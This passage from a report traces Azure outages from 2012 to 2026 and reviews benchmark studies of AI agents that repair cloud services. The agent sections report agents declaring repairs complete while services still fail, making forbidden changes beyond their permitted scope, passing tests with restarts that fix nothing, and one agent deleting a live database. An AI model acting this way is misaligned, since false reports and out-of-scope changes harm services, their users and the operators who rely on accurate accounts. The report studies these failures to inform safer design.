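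A similar rule in 2012 would have kept each healthy VM running until the guest agent in its replacement had connected, and on leap day those agents would never have connected. The rule would have required spare capacity for both copies and some way to keep them from interfering with each other. For clusters without spare capacity, Karpenter has an experimental option that removes the old node first. According to its documentation, Karpenter may then keep removing nodes while earlier replacements are still not working.

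Azure's current repair system for scale sets, which are groups of similar VMs, repairs at most 5 per cent of a set at a time. If the replacement VMs remain unhealthy after repeated repairs, the system suspends automatic repair until someone turns it back on, according to Microsoft's *Automatic instance repairs for Azure Virtual Machine Scale Sets*. Customers can set up an alert for the suspension. The system does not cover VMs that fail during initial setup, which is when the guest agents failed in 2012.

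## Have the same errors recurred in Azure since 2012?

Similar errors have recurred, but in other parts of Azure. In February 2026, recovery from one outage caused a second. In July 2026, a safety check approved the removal of many network devices because it evaluated each one separately. In September 2026, an automatic system repeatedly restarted software on servers in response to a fault outside that software, much as the fabric controller had misdiagnosed servers in 2012. None of the later incidents described here came from a leap-year calculation, and Microsoft now detects failures much sooner.

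### What became of the promises of March 2012

Four of Microsoft's promises dealt directly with the causes of the first outage and the response to it:

| Promise in 2012 | What happened later |
|---|---|
| Test for date errors and scan code for them | Large audits before later leap days |
| Distinguish software faults from hardware faults | Newer repair systems diagnose first, but similar confusion occurred in December 2012 and September 2026 |
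| Raise an alert quickly instead of after 75 minutes | Alarms within half an hour in the later incidents timed below |
| Switch off single management functions instead of all of them | Only indirect evidence |

The work on date errors is the best documented. In 2016 Microsoft mentioned the 2012 outage when it described its preparations for that year's leap day. Microsoft said the code scan before leap day 2020 was part of about nine months of preparation. Engineers audited Azure's services and the libraries and operating systems beneath them, and fixed many leap-year bugs in advance. Microsoft acknowledged the process was not foolproof.

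The evidence for finer controls is that engineers stopped single jobs in 2026, such as a faulty security job in February and a set of gateway updates in September. But these were Microsoft's own jobs, and the promise was about functions that customers use.

### Two storage failures within a year

On 28 December 2012, ten months after leap day, the fabric controller again misread the condition of servers and formatted the disks of working storage servers in one cluster in the South Central US region. Microsoft's *Details of the December 28th, 2012 Windows Azure Storage Disruption* describes three faults that combined. After repairs, staff had forgotten to switch on protection against formatting for about 10 per cent of the cluster's servers. A monitoring system that should have caught the omission was defective. Then a bug made the fabric controller prepare those servers for use as if they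 were new. Azure kept three copies of all data on separate racks, but the unprotected servers were spread across the racks, so some customers lost access to all three copies.

Engineers found a way to rebuild the disks, but tests showed that the fabric controller would interrupt the repair. Each disk had to be locked, and the controller would have treated a locked disk as a sign of a bad server and rebooted the server during the repair. Engineers therefore removed the servers from the controller's management first. They recovered all the data, but the outage lasted more than 62 hours.

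Azure had another date-related failure on 22 February 2013, when the three certificates that secured connections to Azure Storage expired within three minutes of each other. Every region used the same three, so encrypted connections failed worldwide, while unencrypted ones still worked.

Microsoft (2013) explained why nobody had replaced the certificates in time. An internal system called the Secret Store warned teams starting 180 days before a certificate expired. The storage team put new certificates in the store on 7 January and included them in a coming release, but did not mark the release as urgent, so other updates went first. The warnings stopped because the store now held valid certificates, although the servers were still using the old ones. Microsoft promised to check the certificates on live servers as well, and to look for ways to vary certificates by region and expiry date.

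The repair was more cautious than the one in 2012. Engineers spent the afternoon developing and testing a way to replace the certificates, and the tests exposed several problems. They applied it to one region first, which took 90 minutes, and then to the others. Most customers had encrypted access again after about ten hours. Microsoft attributed the caution to "a previous outage", from which it had learned to test a fix properly to avoid a secondary outage. It did not name the previous outage, but the leap-day outage fits the description.

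### The 2014 outage and the case for automation

On 18 November 2014 an engineer switched on a performance improvement across Azure Storage without the usual staged rollout. The code was already installed, so switching it on took only a change of settings. The improvement had run for several weeks on part of the production service, where it made Table storage, one of Azure's storage types, noticeably faster.

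Microsoft's *Final Root Cause Analysis and Improvement Areas* (2014) identifies two mistakes by the engineer. He or she skipped the release stages, thinking that weeks of testing had made a general release low-risk, and also switched the code on for Blob storage, a different type on which nobody had tested it. A bug there sent some servers into an infinite loop. Microsoft reversed the change worldwide within 30 minutes, but the looping servers could not accept new settings, so staff had to restart them.

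The reasoning resembles that behind the 2012 blast update. In both cases, a successful test made engineers confident enough to skip the staged rollout, but the test had not covered the part that failed.

Azure already had a written rule against such releases, but its tools did not enforce it. Microsoft changed the tools so that standard updates had to follow the stages. In TechRadar's *How Microsoft is stamping out Azure failures and improving reliability*, Russinovich said that a policy requiring a person to carry out a step is "just creating opportunities for failure". People misjudge situations and make mistakes even when they try to follow a procedure, so a service of Azure's size has to automate those steps.

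Sean Klein, who runs a programme at Microsoft that reviews production incidents, instead calls "human error" a dangerous myth in *The Time It Wasn't DNS* and looks for weaknesses in the surrounding system. The two views are compatible in the 2014 case, where the remedy was a tool that would have stopped the engineer, but they diverge when the tool itself is wrong. Automation removes slips in carrying out a step, but its developers must still foresee the situations in which it will run.

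By 2020 Azure had a company-wide procedure, which del Amo Casado (2020), in *Advancing safe deployment practices*, describes:

1. Teams test a change together with related services in a shared test environment.
2. The change goes to "canary" regions, which are complete Azure regions with a small set of invited customers.
3. A pilot phase exposes it to more kinds of hardware.
4. It spreads to more and more regions. Azure pairs its regions for backup, and a change reaches one member of a pair before the other.

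Central policies set the health signals and the waiting times between stages, so developers cannot shorten the waiting times on their own. These times take into account that different customers' use peaks at different hours.

This procedure would probably have caught the incompatible network component of 2012 if one of the health signals covered VMs' network connections. It would not have caught the date error, because a staged deployment reveals only faults that appear during the rollout. A guest agent released in January could have passed every stage and still failed on 29 February.

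The procedure also allows exceptions in emergencies. Azure can still change everything at once to close an extremely critical security hole, and it can speed up a fix when customers are already badly affected and the benefit outweighs the risk of a new fault. Del Amo Casado calls such exceptions very rare. The leap-day repair would have been a candidate for one, so whether to rush a similar repair is still a matter of judgement.

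### A recovery that caused a second outage

The incident that unfolded most like the leap-day outage began on 2 February 2026. An automatic security job was supposed to turn off anonymous access, which lets anyone read files without signing in, on storage accounts where Microsoft did not need it. Because of a data error, the job also turned it off on accounts that held small programs that VMs download during setup. Customers in many regions could no longer reliably create or scale VMs.

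The job started region by region, as the deployment rules required. But Microsoft said a defect in the health assessment let the wrong list of accounts spread quickly to many regions. Engineers found and stopped the job after three and a quarter hours.

Engineers tested the reversal in one region and then applied it region by region. This avoided the mistake of 2012, but a second outage followed. As access returned, a large backlog of blocked work resumed at once and overloaded the service that issues sign-in credentials to Azure programs in the East US region. Programs that failed to get credentials retried, adding to the load. Azure then routed some of these retries to West US and overloaded the service there too.

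Engineers twice added capacity without success. They finally cut off all traffic to the service, let its servers recover and readmitted requests gradually. A test of the reversal could hardly have revealed this problem unless the test region had a similar backlog of work.

A power failure in West US five days later had a milder version of the same effect. So many servers needed recovery at once that the systems coordinating the recovery slowed down. Microsoft said it was considering a limit on simultaneous recovery actions, which Autopilot already had in 2007.

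Azure's engineers have also accepted longer outages to make repairs safer. On 24 April 2026 they reversed a faulty update to a networking service in East US one group of servers at a time, which took almost four hours in one zone. Microsoft said it had deliberately put protecting the parts that still worked ahead of speed. Its engineers made the opposite choice for the seven clusters in 2012. Working in stages also carried the risk that service would seem to have recovered when the reversal had not reached every group. This happened in another zone, and the fault returned there hours later.

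### The West US outage of 23 July 2026

On 23 July 2026 a repair meant to make the network more reliable cut off the West US region from the outside for almost five hours. Traffic inside the region was unaffected. The fullest account comes from Microsoft's own review, which the reliability engineer Lorin Hochstein quotes passage by passage in Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (2026). The failure developed as follows:

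1. Microsoft started a repair on one optical device, part of the fibre network, because it posed a reliability risk.
2. A system that works out which equipment a repair will affect wrongly added every optical device carrying traffic out of one datacenter.
3. A safety check, which should have made sure that at least one of the datacenter's two redundant paths stayed open, approved the work.
4. Azure withdrew the network routes through all these devices at about the same time, and the datacenter lost its connection to Microsoft's wide-area network.
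5. An automatic recovery system detected the failure and tried several times to restore the devices, but it needed the connection that had just gone down.

The safety check failed because it examined the devices one at a time. If device A is on the first path and device B is on the second, removing either one is safe because the other still works. Both devices therefore pass the check, but removing both leaves no path. The check's designers had not expected a request that covered all the devices in a datacenter.

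Azure's update domains had long guarded against this mistake in server updates, because the fabric controller compared the servers with one another before updating them. But the network check in 2026, like the three-timeout rule of 2012, evaluated each machine separately.

Engineers had trouble finding the cause because physical links still appeared healthy and the failure looked like a problem in routing between Azure and other companies' networks. Staff stopped all physical work in the region but could not connect the outage with the repair, because the repair's preparatory steps had not succeeded. Hochstein guesses that the repair therefore never appeared in the log of completed changes.

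Barua (2026), in *The July 23 2026 Azure West US Outage*, reconstructs the timing from Microsoft's preliminary review:

| UTC | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:44 PM | The work starts; customers lose access and Azure's services detect a problem |
| 2:45 PM | Engineers begin to examine traffic, routing and recent changes |
| 4:00–5:45 PM | They narrow the search to abnormal routing and link it to recent fibre maintenance |
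| 5:45 PM | They start to reverse the maintenance request |
| 6:26 PM | The reversal is complete |
| 7:41 PM | All affected Azure services have recovered |

Barua counted 19 other companies' services that reported trouble linked to the outage. Sixteen still had open incidents after Azure declared its own recovery complete.

flyingpenguin's *Bad Brain*, a sharply critical blog post, points out that engineers took three hours to find a change in Microsoft's own records that had begun in the same minute as the outage. Several of Azure's monitoring products were among the affected services. The post, written from the preliminary review, also asks whether the safety check received the original request or the widened one. Microsoft later explained that the check could not handle the number of devices, which suggests that it received the widened request and so had the information it needed to reject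 it.

### The restart loop of 29 September 2026

The closest recent parallel to the fabric controller's wrong diagnosis occurred in Azure's Sweden Central region on 29 September 2026, when requests to the Azure OpenAI Service and related AI services failed intermittently or ran slowly for almost six hours.

These services depended on a shared backend that looked up customers' account settings. The backend ran as many identical instances, which read from a database and a cache (a fast temporary store). A routine software deployment elsewhere emptied another service's caches at the busiest time of day. Two further defects made that service send most of its lookups straight to the backend, raising the backend's traffic to about 20 times the normal level. The backend's servers soon ran out of capacity for new network connections.

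Microsoft attributes the length of the outage mainly to the backend's health check, which required each instance to connect to the database. When an instance could not connect, Azure restarted it, but the restart did not free enough connections, so the instance failed its next check too. Meanwhile, the remaining instances had more work. If half the instances are restarting, the load on the rest doubles, and callers' retries raise it further.

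Almost four hours into the outage, engineers confirmed that the database was healthy. They added instances, processing power and memory, but the loop continued. At 3:40 PM UTC they changed the check so that it no longer depended on a remote connection. Service began to recover, and the outage ended 18 minutes later.

A health check that includes the database can correctly show that an instance is temporarily unable to serve customers. The mistake was to restart the instance because of that result, since a restart helps only if the fault is inside the instance. The three-timeout rule had led to a similar mistake in 2012. The harm in Sweden Central was more contained because Azure restarted each instance in place, affecting one region, and did not expose healthy work to the fault by moving it.

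### Faster alarms, slow diagnosis

Microsoft's promise to raise alerts sooner has held up well in these incidents. Finding the cause has not become similarly quick:

| Start of incident | First detection | Cause found or correction begun |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2012 (Pacific time) | 75 minutes | 2 hours 38 minutes |
| 22 February 2013 | 15 minutes | Within 46 minutes |
| 18 November 2014 | "Within minutes" | Within 30 minutes |
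| 2 February 2026 | 26 minutes | 3 hours 15 minutes |
| 24 April 2026 | 8 minutes | 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 23 July 2026 | Less than a minute | 3 hours 1 minute |
| 29 September 2026 | 14 minutes | 5 hours 37 minutes |
| 30 September 2026 | 13 minutes | 3 hours 25 minutes |

The comparison is rough because the reviews do not all record the same milestones. It over-represents slow cases, since an outage that engineers understand within minutes is less likely to grow large enough for a detailed review. Azure is also far bigger than it was in 2012. Still, in four of the five incidents from 2026, engineers took longer to understand the outage than their predecessors did on leap day.

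### Do reliable systems fail through their safeguards?

Hochstein proposed a general explanation for such cases in Surfing Complexity's *A conjecture on why reliable systems fail* (2017), nine years before the West US outage. Under this conjecture, once a system is reliable enough, most of its major incidents will involve either a person's attempt to fix a minor incident or unexpected behaviour in a part whose main purpose is to improve reliability.

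Hochstein drew the idea from outages at Amazon. In February 2017 a storage outage began while staff were investigating a slow billing system. In September 2015 healthy database servers took themselves out of service by following a procedure presumably meant to protect against faults. In October 2012 the program that monitored the health of storage servers had a memory leak. According to InfoQ's summary of his view, one reason for the pattern is that making a system more reliable usually makes it more complex, which gives its parts more ways to interact unexpectedly.

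The Azure incidents fit to different degrees:

| Incident | Role of a repair or safeguard | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| February 2012 | Service healing spread the first failure; a manual repair caused the second | Strong |
| December 2012 | A protection was missing; a bug in the fabric controller did the damage | Partial |
| February 2013 | Warnings stopped too early | Weak |
| November 2014 | The change was mainly a performance improvement | Weak |
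| 2 February 2026 | A security job started the outage; recovery and retries caused the second | Partial |
| 23 July 2026 | A repair started the outage; a safety check approved it | Strong |
| 29 September 2026 | A routine deployment started the outage; automatic restarts prolonged it | Strong for its length, not its start |

Another strong case is the July 2012 outage in West Europe, where a limit meant to prevent cascading network failures helped cause one in a cluster. Mike Neil, the general manager of Windows Azure, explained that staff had added capacity to the cluster without raising its limit on connections. Growing traffic exceeded the limit, and the resulting flood of management messages triggered bugs in the network hardware. The cluster lost its outside connections for nearly two and a half hours.

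These cases support a modest version of the conjecture: repairs and safeguards can start, spread or prolong a large outage, and in Azure they have done so repeatedly. The cases do not show that this is true of most major incidents, because they were chosen partly for their resemblance to the leap-day outage. "Involve" is also a loose standard, since almost every large service has health checks and retries, and almost every long outage includes an attempted repair.

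The cases also don't show that Azure would be better off with less automatic recovery. Suppose a service has 1,000 faults in a year, and its safeguards stop 990 of them from becoming outages. If safeguards help cause or worsen eight of the remaining ten, they are involved in 80 per cent of the outages even though they prevented 99 per cent of the possible ones.

Microsoft's *After an incident* explains that smaller problems with a well-understood cause get only a short statement. Under this policy, a fault that never reaches customers gets no public notice, so successful recovery appears mainly in reviews of larger failures. After the 2014 outage, an automatic mechanism restored almost every affected VM. On 30 September 2026, network gateways that could not fetch their settings reverted to the last working copy after about half an hour and reconnected by themselves, more than an hour before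 engineers found the cause.

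## How do AI remediation agents behave when their repairs keep failing?

After a failed repair, current AI agents can look for another explanation and try a different fix, which the 2012 recovery rules could not do. In tests, however, the agents tend to pursue the first fault they notice, treat symptoms rather than causes, and report success while the service is still failing. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, in which researchers deliberately break a test system and score the agent's repair. Published results from live services are rare and mostly come from the agents' developers.

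### How a remediation agent works

A remediation agent is an AI system that diagnoses faults in running services and repairs them. A large language model receives an alert, gathers information through software tools and uses the results to choose the next step. Vendors often sell these systems as "SRE agents", after site reliability engineering, the engineers' name for this field.

Eshun, Murage and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines*, divide the work into eight stages: detect, triage, diagnose, plan, approve, remediate, verify and learn. An example from Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, helps to make this concrete. A new release of a payment service never discards old data from its memory. As the memory fills, payments slow down, and the checkout program retries them, which adds load. An agent might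 respond as follows:

1. An alert reports slow checkouts, and the agent groups it with related alerts.
2. The agent reads the payment service's measurements and finds that memory use began to rise after the new release.
3. It plans to restore the previous release, and a policy check determines whether a person must approve this.
4. It restores the release, then checks that checkouts are fast again and that the backlog of requests has cleared.

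Restarting the payment service would also speed up checkouts, but only until the memory filled again. An agent that checked only whether the alert had stopped would count the restart as a success.

The three-timeout rule of 2012 had far less to work with:

| | Azure's rule in 2012 | A remediation agent |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Whether the guest agent made contact | Alerts, measurements, logs, recent changes, sometimes source code |
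| Available repairs | Reinstall the VM, then move every VM off the server | Restart, add capacity, restore an earlier version, change a setting, correct the code |
| After a failure | Repeat the step, then take the next fixed step | Can form a new diagnosis and choose another repair |
| Consistency | Same response every time | Response can differ between runs |

The second column is typical of the agents that *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested with 19 tools. Agents also gather a good deal of evidence before they act. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) counted about 19 to 28 read-only commands before an agent's first change to the system.

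### How much authority agents have

Some agents only make suggestions, while others act without supervision. Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, distinguishes five levels:

| Level | Name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Advisory | The agent suggests a repair and a person carries it out |
| 1 | Supervised | The agent carries out the repair after a person approves it |
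| 2 | Monitored | The agent acts alone and a person reviews the result later |
| 3 | Autonomous | The agent handles approved kinds of incident without people |
| 4 | Self-improving | The agent can also revise its own procedures |

Few published systems have been tested at the higher levels. Zhao and colleagues searched the research literature up to August 2026 and classified 22 systems by what their developers had tested. Fourteen gave advice, six investigated without changing anything, and only two could change a live system.

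Nissist carries out actions that its built-in tools support and leaves the rest to on-call engineers. Its developers tested it with 20 engineers and five incidents. STRATUS lets only one of its agents make repairs and can undo a change that makes matters worse. Its developers tested it on benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues found no controlled comparison of outcomes in production for either system.

Commercial products vary too. Eshun and colleagues compared eight from vendors' descriptions as of mid-2026:

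| Product | How it handles repairs |
|---|---|
| Databricks Genie ZeroOps (preview) | Tests a fix on copied data and applies it after a user approves |
| Acceldata ADM | Carries out approved procedures |
| Dynatrace Davis AI with Workflows | Starts workflows that can restart software or restore an earlier version |
| Datadog Bits AI with Workflow Automation | Investigates; workflows allow repairs with human approval |
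| PagerDuty SRE Agent with Runbook Automation | Investigates and proposes steps; a separate tool runs set procedures |
| ServiceNow's AI agents | Investigate and carry out repairs through ServiceNow's workflows |
| Monte Carlo | Leaves most repairs to people |
| IBM Databand | Has no automated repair |

The comparison gives no retry limit for any of these products and does not specify when they hand a failing repair to a person. It also omits Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent and Amazon's AWS DevOps Agent. Another product, Devin Oncall, is advertised as having an agent that "escalates to a human when needed", but how useful that is depends on how well the agent recognises the need.

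### An agent that kept failing

*Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), an early study, shows the simplest form of the problem. The researchers built four agents to manage VMs in Azure. Three wrote programs, commands or configuration files, using a model based on GPT-4. The fourth clicked through Azure's web portal, using GPT-4o. The eleven tasks were routine management rather than emergency repair. Three involved creating VMs, three changing them and five monitoring them.

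| Method | Creating VMs | Changing VMs | Monitoring VMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python programs | 67% (4.5 steps) | 67% (2 steps) | 80% (1.25 steps) |
| Typed commands | 100% (1.6 steps) | 67% (3 steps) | 80% (1 step) |
| Configuration files | 100% (2 steps) | 33% (5 steps) | 40% (2.5 steps) |
| Web portal | 33% (46 steps) | 67% (20 steps) | 100% (2.75 steps) |

The percentages are success rates, and the step counts are averages for successful attempts. With so few tasks, one more success or failure could change a rate considerably.

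After an early mistake, the web agent often got stuck in what Yang and colleagues call a loop of repeated failures. When it had to create several VMs on one network, it continued until it reached the researchers' limit of 100 steps, at which point the trial counted as a failure.

Yang and colleagues propose that agents detect repeated failures or inconsistent states and return control to the user. Software outside the agent would raise an alarm when the agent's behaviour passed set thresholds. They do not suggest threshold values and did not test the idea.

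The agents that wrote code received precise error messages and could sometimes correct themselves. The web agent learned less from each failure because the web portal's errors were harder to interpret. This observation is still useful, although the models are now old.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) supports this with a more controlled experiment, in which failed agents went back to an earlier point in their task and tried again. Rerunning the agent alone fixed 16 per cent of the failures. One version of the repair also told the agent which check it had failed, and its success rate was 45 per cent.

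In another test, the researchers introduced five kinds of failure into 25 runs. A retry fixed only one kind, in which the agent had drifted from its goal. When the agent's tools were broken, a retry returned the same broken result. An automatic cut-off was more useful in that case, ending loops after 10 steps instead of 30. These agents were not repairing cloud services, but the leap-day retries similarly failed because they ran the same faulty software again.

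### What happens after a wrong diagnosis

Benchmarks can show whether an agent learns from a failed repair only if they distinguish real repairs from temporary ones. Two widely used benchmarks from 2025 did this poorly. AIOpsLab counted a repair as successful if every service was running afterwards, and ITBench did so if the alert had cleared. According to Clark and colleagues, a script that repeatedly restarted programs could pass 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems without correcting the faults. An agent might therefore score well on such a test by using the kind of repeated restart that prolonged the Sweden Central outage.

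SREGym has 90 problems and checks both the fault and the health of the system. Clark and colleagues tested Stratus, Claude Code and Codex with models from early 2026. The agents repaired between 40 and 79 per cent of the problems, depending on the agent, the model and whether the researchers added unrelated disturbances.

Agents often succeeded even after a wrong diagnosis. Some applied a standard remedy that happened to work. Others noticed that the failure persisted, formed a new explanation and tried again. The number of repair attempts is available for Stratus only:

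| Model and conditions | Repaired after correct diagnosis | Repaired after wrong diagnosis | Average attempts after correct diagnosis | Average attempts after wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89% | 62% | 1.88 | 3.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with disturbances | 77% | 44% | 1.55 | 1.61 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 68% | 22% | 1.79 | 1.90 |
| Kimi K2.5, with disturbances | 70% | 25% | 1.56 | 1.51 |

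In the first row, the agent investigated much more when it made extra attempts. It ran an average of 66 read-only commands during the repair after a wrong diagnosis, compared with 17 after a correct one. This improves on the three-timeout rule, which gathered no new evidence between attempts. But the agent made many more attempts in only one of the four conditions. With disturbances, it often ran out of time, which may explain part of the difference.

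The agents also consistently treated the first plausible abnormality as the cause. In one problem, a database had the wrong password, so a program that depended on it kept crashing, but agents often blamed a shortage of memory. In one run, the agent mentioned the password setting several times as a possible cause but still blamed memory.

In another problem, a disk returned occasional read errors. None of the nine runs without disturbances identified the faulty disk. The agents attributed the errors to lost connections, heavy use or poor error handling in the application, and none proposed the standard disk checks. This is the reverse of the leap-day mistake, in which Azure's software treated a software fault as a hardware failure. A wider choice of evidence did not help the agents because they did not consult the evidence that would have identified the cause.

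Newer models can make similar mistakes. *DiagDBench* (2026) describes an agent based on GPT-6 Astra that spent ten rounds trying to fix a slow database. It inspected locks, ended sessions and refreshed the database's statistics. These steps helped modestly, but new connections kept replacing those it removed. A human administrator commented that the agent should have traced the recurring updates to the program sending them, and that ending active sessions could disrupt other people's work. This is only one case, so it does not show how often the model behaves this way.

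### Stopping too soon and changing too much

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on when agents stop. It tested ten combinations of model and agent software on 20 repair tasks, in 3,000 trials. Each task used a working application, such as an online shop or a workplace chat service, with simulated customer traffic. The agent had an hour to find and repair the fault.

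A repair had to pass two tests. First, the service had to handle new traffic properly for three minutes after the agent finished. Second, the repair had to survive a restart or a repeat of the event that triggered the fault, without damaging data or changing anything outside the permitted scope.

The best configuration passed 64.3 per cent of its trials. Averaged over all its reasoning settings, GPT-6 Astra passed 59 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54 per cent, while the weakest models passed 26 per cent. Fu and colleagues recorded the following problems in the 1,948 failed trials, some of which had more than one:

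| Problem | Failed trials |
|---|---|
| The original fault or the damage it had caused remained | 809 |
| The repair did not survive a restart or the next trigger | 782 |
| The agent declared success while the service was still performing badly | 756 |
| The agent changed something it was not permitted to change | 448 |
| The agent ran out of time or steps | 317 |

Agents usually found a first correct step quickly, in a median of 3.3 minutes. In tasks with several faults, however, they made only part of the necessary repair in 595 trials and declared the repair complete in 549 of them. Only 15 of the 595 passed.

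Agents failed 672 of the 1,638 trials in which they took every necessary action. In about half of those failures, the service had not recovered when the agent stopped, often because duplicate records or a backlog of work remained. In most of the others, the agent broke a safety rule, sometimes by changing a setting that it had already corrected. In 38 trials, for example, the agent corrected the number of database connections and then raised it above the permitted maximum.

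Agents that made no further changes after the full repair passed 70 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for those that kept making changes. Those that finished within two minutes passed 72 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for those that took ten minutes or more. Fu and colleagues conclude that agents should check the service under load and leave a correct repair alone.

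The extra changes may not have caused all the additional failures. An agent may keep working because it can see that the service has not recovered, so harder cases would take longer. Fu and colleagues partly address this by comparing trials of the same task. In 11 of 12 tasks with enough data, agents that stopped within two minutes did better than those that waited at least five.

More reasoning made little difference to the pass rate. Among the eight models with five reasoning settings, it rose from 39.2 per cent at the lowest setting to 43.8 per cent at the highest, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The average cost more than doubled.

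In this benchmark, an agent either declares the repair finished or runs out of time. It cannot earn credit by handing the problem to a person. The results therefore show that the agents judge poorly when a repair is complete, but not whether they would ask for help if they had the option.

### How often repairs do harm

Agents made forbidden changes in 448 trials, about 15 per cent of all trials in *Incident-Arena*. In 261 of them, the agent changed a different part of the system from the one that contained the fault. These counts measure rule-breaking rather than damage, since some of the changes may have been harmless.

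In other benchmarks too, a correct diagnosis does not guarantee a suitable repair. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (2026) counts a repair as valid only if both the action and its target suit the incident. According to Fu and colleagues, 39.5 to 62 per cent of correctly diagnosed incidents in that benchmark still received an invalid repair. They also cite DBA-Bench, a test of database repair, in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4 per cent of cases and the best automated system 17.9 per cent.

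An agent can also diagnose a fault when nothing has failed. ORCA-bench, another 2026 benchmark, has 1,079 cases, of which 195 contain no fault. Its agents examine recorded data and make no repairs, so it measures false diagnoses but not their consequences. Fu and colleagues report that the weakest model invented an implausible cause in 40 per cent of its reports.

*SRE-Marathon* measures harm to users more directly. It introduces about 60 faults into a running application within an hour, so an agent usually faces several at once. It compares the share of failed or slow customer requests with the share in a run where nobody attempts a repair.

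Tian and colleagues tested nine AI-based methods, each with two inexpensive models, and one fixed-rule method. No method repaired more than 2.4 per cent of the faults while they were active. With Kimi K2.5, five of the nine AI methods left users worse off than if no repair had been attempted. With GPT-5.6 Luna, only one did, by less than 1 per cent. The fixed-rule method also made service worse, by 11 per cent.

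The comparison with no repair has limited reliability because the researchers had only one run without repair for each application. With Kimi K2.5, a method called OpsMem was associated with 24 per cent more disruption than no repair, although it made only five changes in three runs. Another method made no changes, yet its result differed from the run without repair by about 7 per cent, so some of the difference must come from ordinary variation between runs.

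The repair rate was also low because the test was hard. Each fault lasted only 4 to 12 minutes before the researchers removed it, and agents worked in sessions of less than two minutes. In separate tests with five faults that stayed until the end, one of the agents repaired half. With ten faults, it repaired 18 per cent. The conditions differed in other ways too, but the results suggest that agents do much better with a few lasting faults than with many brief ones.

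The agents usually acted on the right part of the system but did not fix it. One agent made 46 changes, 44 of them to services whose faults it never repaired. In another run, Claude Code identified the affected service, tried two ineffective settings and submitted a correction that the safety software rejected. It then chose the right repair, restoring the previous version, but the earlier attempts had used so much time that the fault expired before the repair could take effect.

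### An AI repair system in Azure's network

In June 2026 Malik, who works for Microsoft's Azure Networking group, described an agent system that repairs network equipment at a major cloud provider. It divides the work among four agents:

- The intake agent classifies the incident, gathers background information and decides whether the system may handle it.
- The planning agent identifies a likely cause and writes a plan, including conditions for success and for abandoning the repair.
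- The execution agent records the equipment's current state, makes the changes and checks intermediate results.
- The verification agent checks the equipment afterwards, watches for a relapse and reverses the change if the repair has failed.

Software outside the agents restricts which equipment each one can work on, how quickly it can act and how many devices it can affect at once. Before a change, the software estimates which customers would suffer if it went wrong, and checks whether enough spare equipment is available and whether other work could make the harm worse. If the risk exceeds a set limit, the software blocks the change and calls a person.

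A similar check failed in Azure's West US region a month later because it examined network devices one at a time. Malik's list includes a check for other work in progress, but the paper does not explain how the software evaluates a single request covering many devices. It also does not establish whether the West US equipment used this system.

If too many repairs of one kind fail within a set period, the system automatically reduces the agents' authority for that kind of incident. If failures rise across all kinds, the whole system can return to giving advice only. This safeguard is broader than a retry limit because it combines evidence from different incidents. People also take over when an agent does not respond in time or has too little confidence in its diagnosis.

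For important decisions, several separate runs of AI models must agree. This can catch random mistakes, but the runs may all be wrong if they rely on the same misleading evidence. Zhao and colleagues similarly write that agreement among voting agents in another system reduces shared errors but does not remove them.

Malik reports these results:

| Measure | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Incidents resolved without people | More than 90% for well-understood failures |
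| Time to resolve them | Minutes instead of hours |
| Unnecessary repairs | Less than 5% of cases, with no effect visible to customers |
| Automatic reversals | A small percentage of attempts, all completed within their time limits |
| Critical incidents | None |

These results are encouraging, but Malik is reporting on an employer's system and provides no independent evaluation. The paper does not give the number of incidents, the length of the trial or the failure rates at which agents lose authority. If the system made 10,000 repairs, an error rate just below 5 per cent would mean almost 500 unnecessary ones. The 90 per cent figure also covers only familiar failures, for which a fixed procedure might work well. The system passes unfamiliar failures like the leap-day error to people, provided it recognises them as unfamiliar.

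### Have AI agents enlarged real outages?

AI agents have damaged live systems, but the clearest published examples did not begin as attempts to repair an outage. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) lists several first-hand accounts, including Jason Lemkin's posts from July 2025 and Grigorev's *How I dropped our production database* from March 2026. Lemkin's AI coding agent deleted a live database while he was using it to build an application.

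Clark and colleagues also refer to outages that AI-generated code caused at major services. They cite a March 2026 Business Insider report that Amazon tightened its controls on code changes after several outages, including one caused by AI. Faulty code from an AI system is a different problem from an agent that worsens an outage while trying to repair it, although the same agent could do both.

None of these sources contains a confirmed case of the second kind. That is weak evidence that such cases are rare, because a case can be confirmed only if the company discloses both the outage and the agent's part in it. Outsiders would also need a record of the agent's actions to separate the harm it did from what the original fault would have done anyway. Without Microsoft's account of the leap-day outage, for example, the failed repair of the seven clusters would have looked like part of the original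 failure.

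## What should a remediation agent take from the 2012 design?

A remediation agent should limit automatic repair, as Azure did in 2012. But when a server reached a limit, Azure moved healthy VMs before anyone had looked at the server, and an agent should not copy that.

| Feature in 2012 | For an agent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed limit of three attempts | Keep | An automatic cut-off shortened loops in one experiment with AI agents |
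| A threshold across the whole cluster | Keep, and also count failed moves | Current repair systems have such limits, but the agent benchmarks do not test them |
| Limits enforced outside the failing component | Keep | Used in a benchmark and in production; no separate measurement of the effect |
| Calling a person triggers more repairs | Change | Inference from leap day |
| Each server's failures counted alone | Change | Inference from leap day, with assumed odds |
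| Silence taken as a hardware fault | Change | Leap day; a similar mistake in Sweden Central in 2026 |
| Urgent repairs exempt from staging | Change | Leap day; the 2014 storage outage |

The last row describes a decision by engineers, but an agent with permission to change many servers could make the same one.

### Limits worth keeping

An agent needs a fixed limit on attempts because a language model may not stop by itself. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) gives an example from the code of Bisheng, a platform for building AI applications. The program calls a model, runs any web search the model requests, adds the result to the conversation, and calls the model again. The model's replies determine whether the loop continues.

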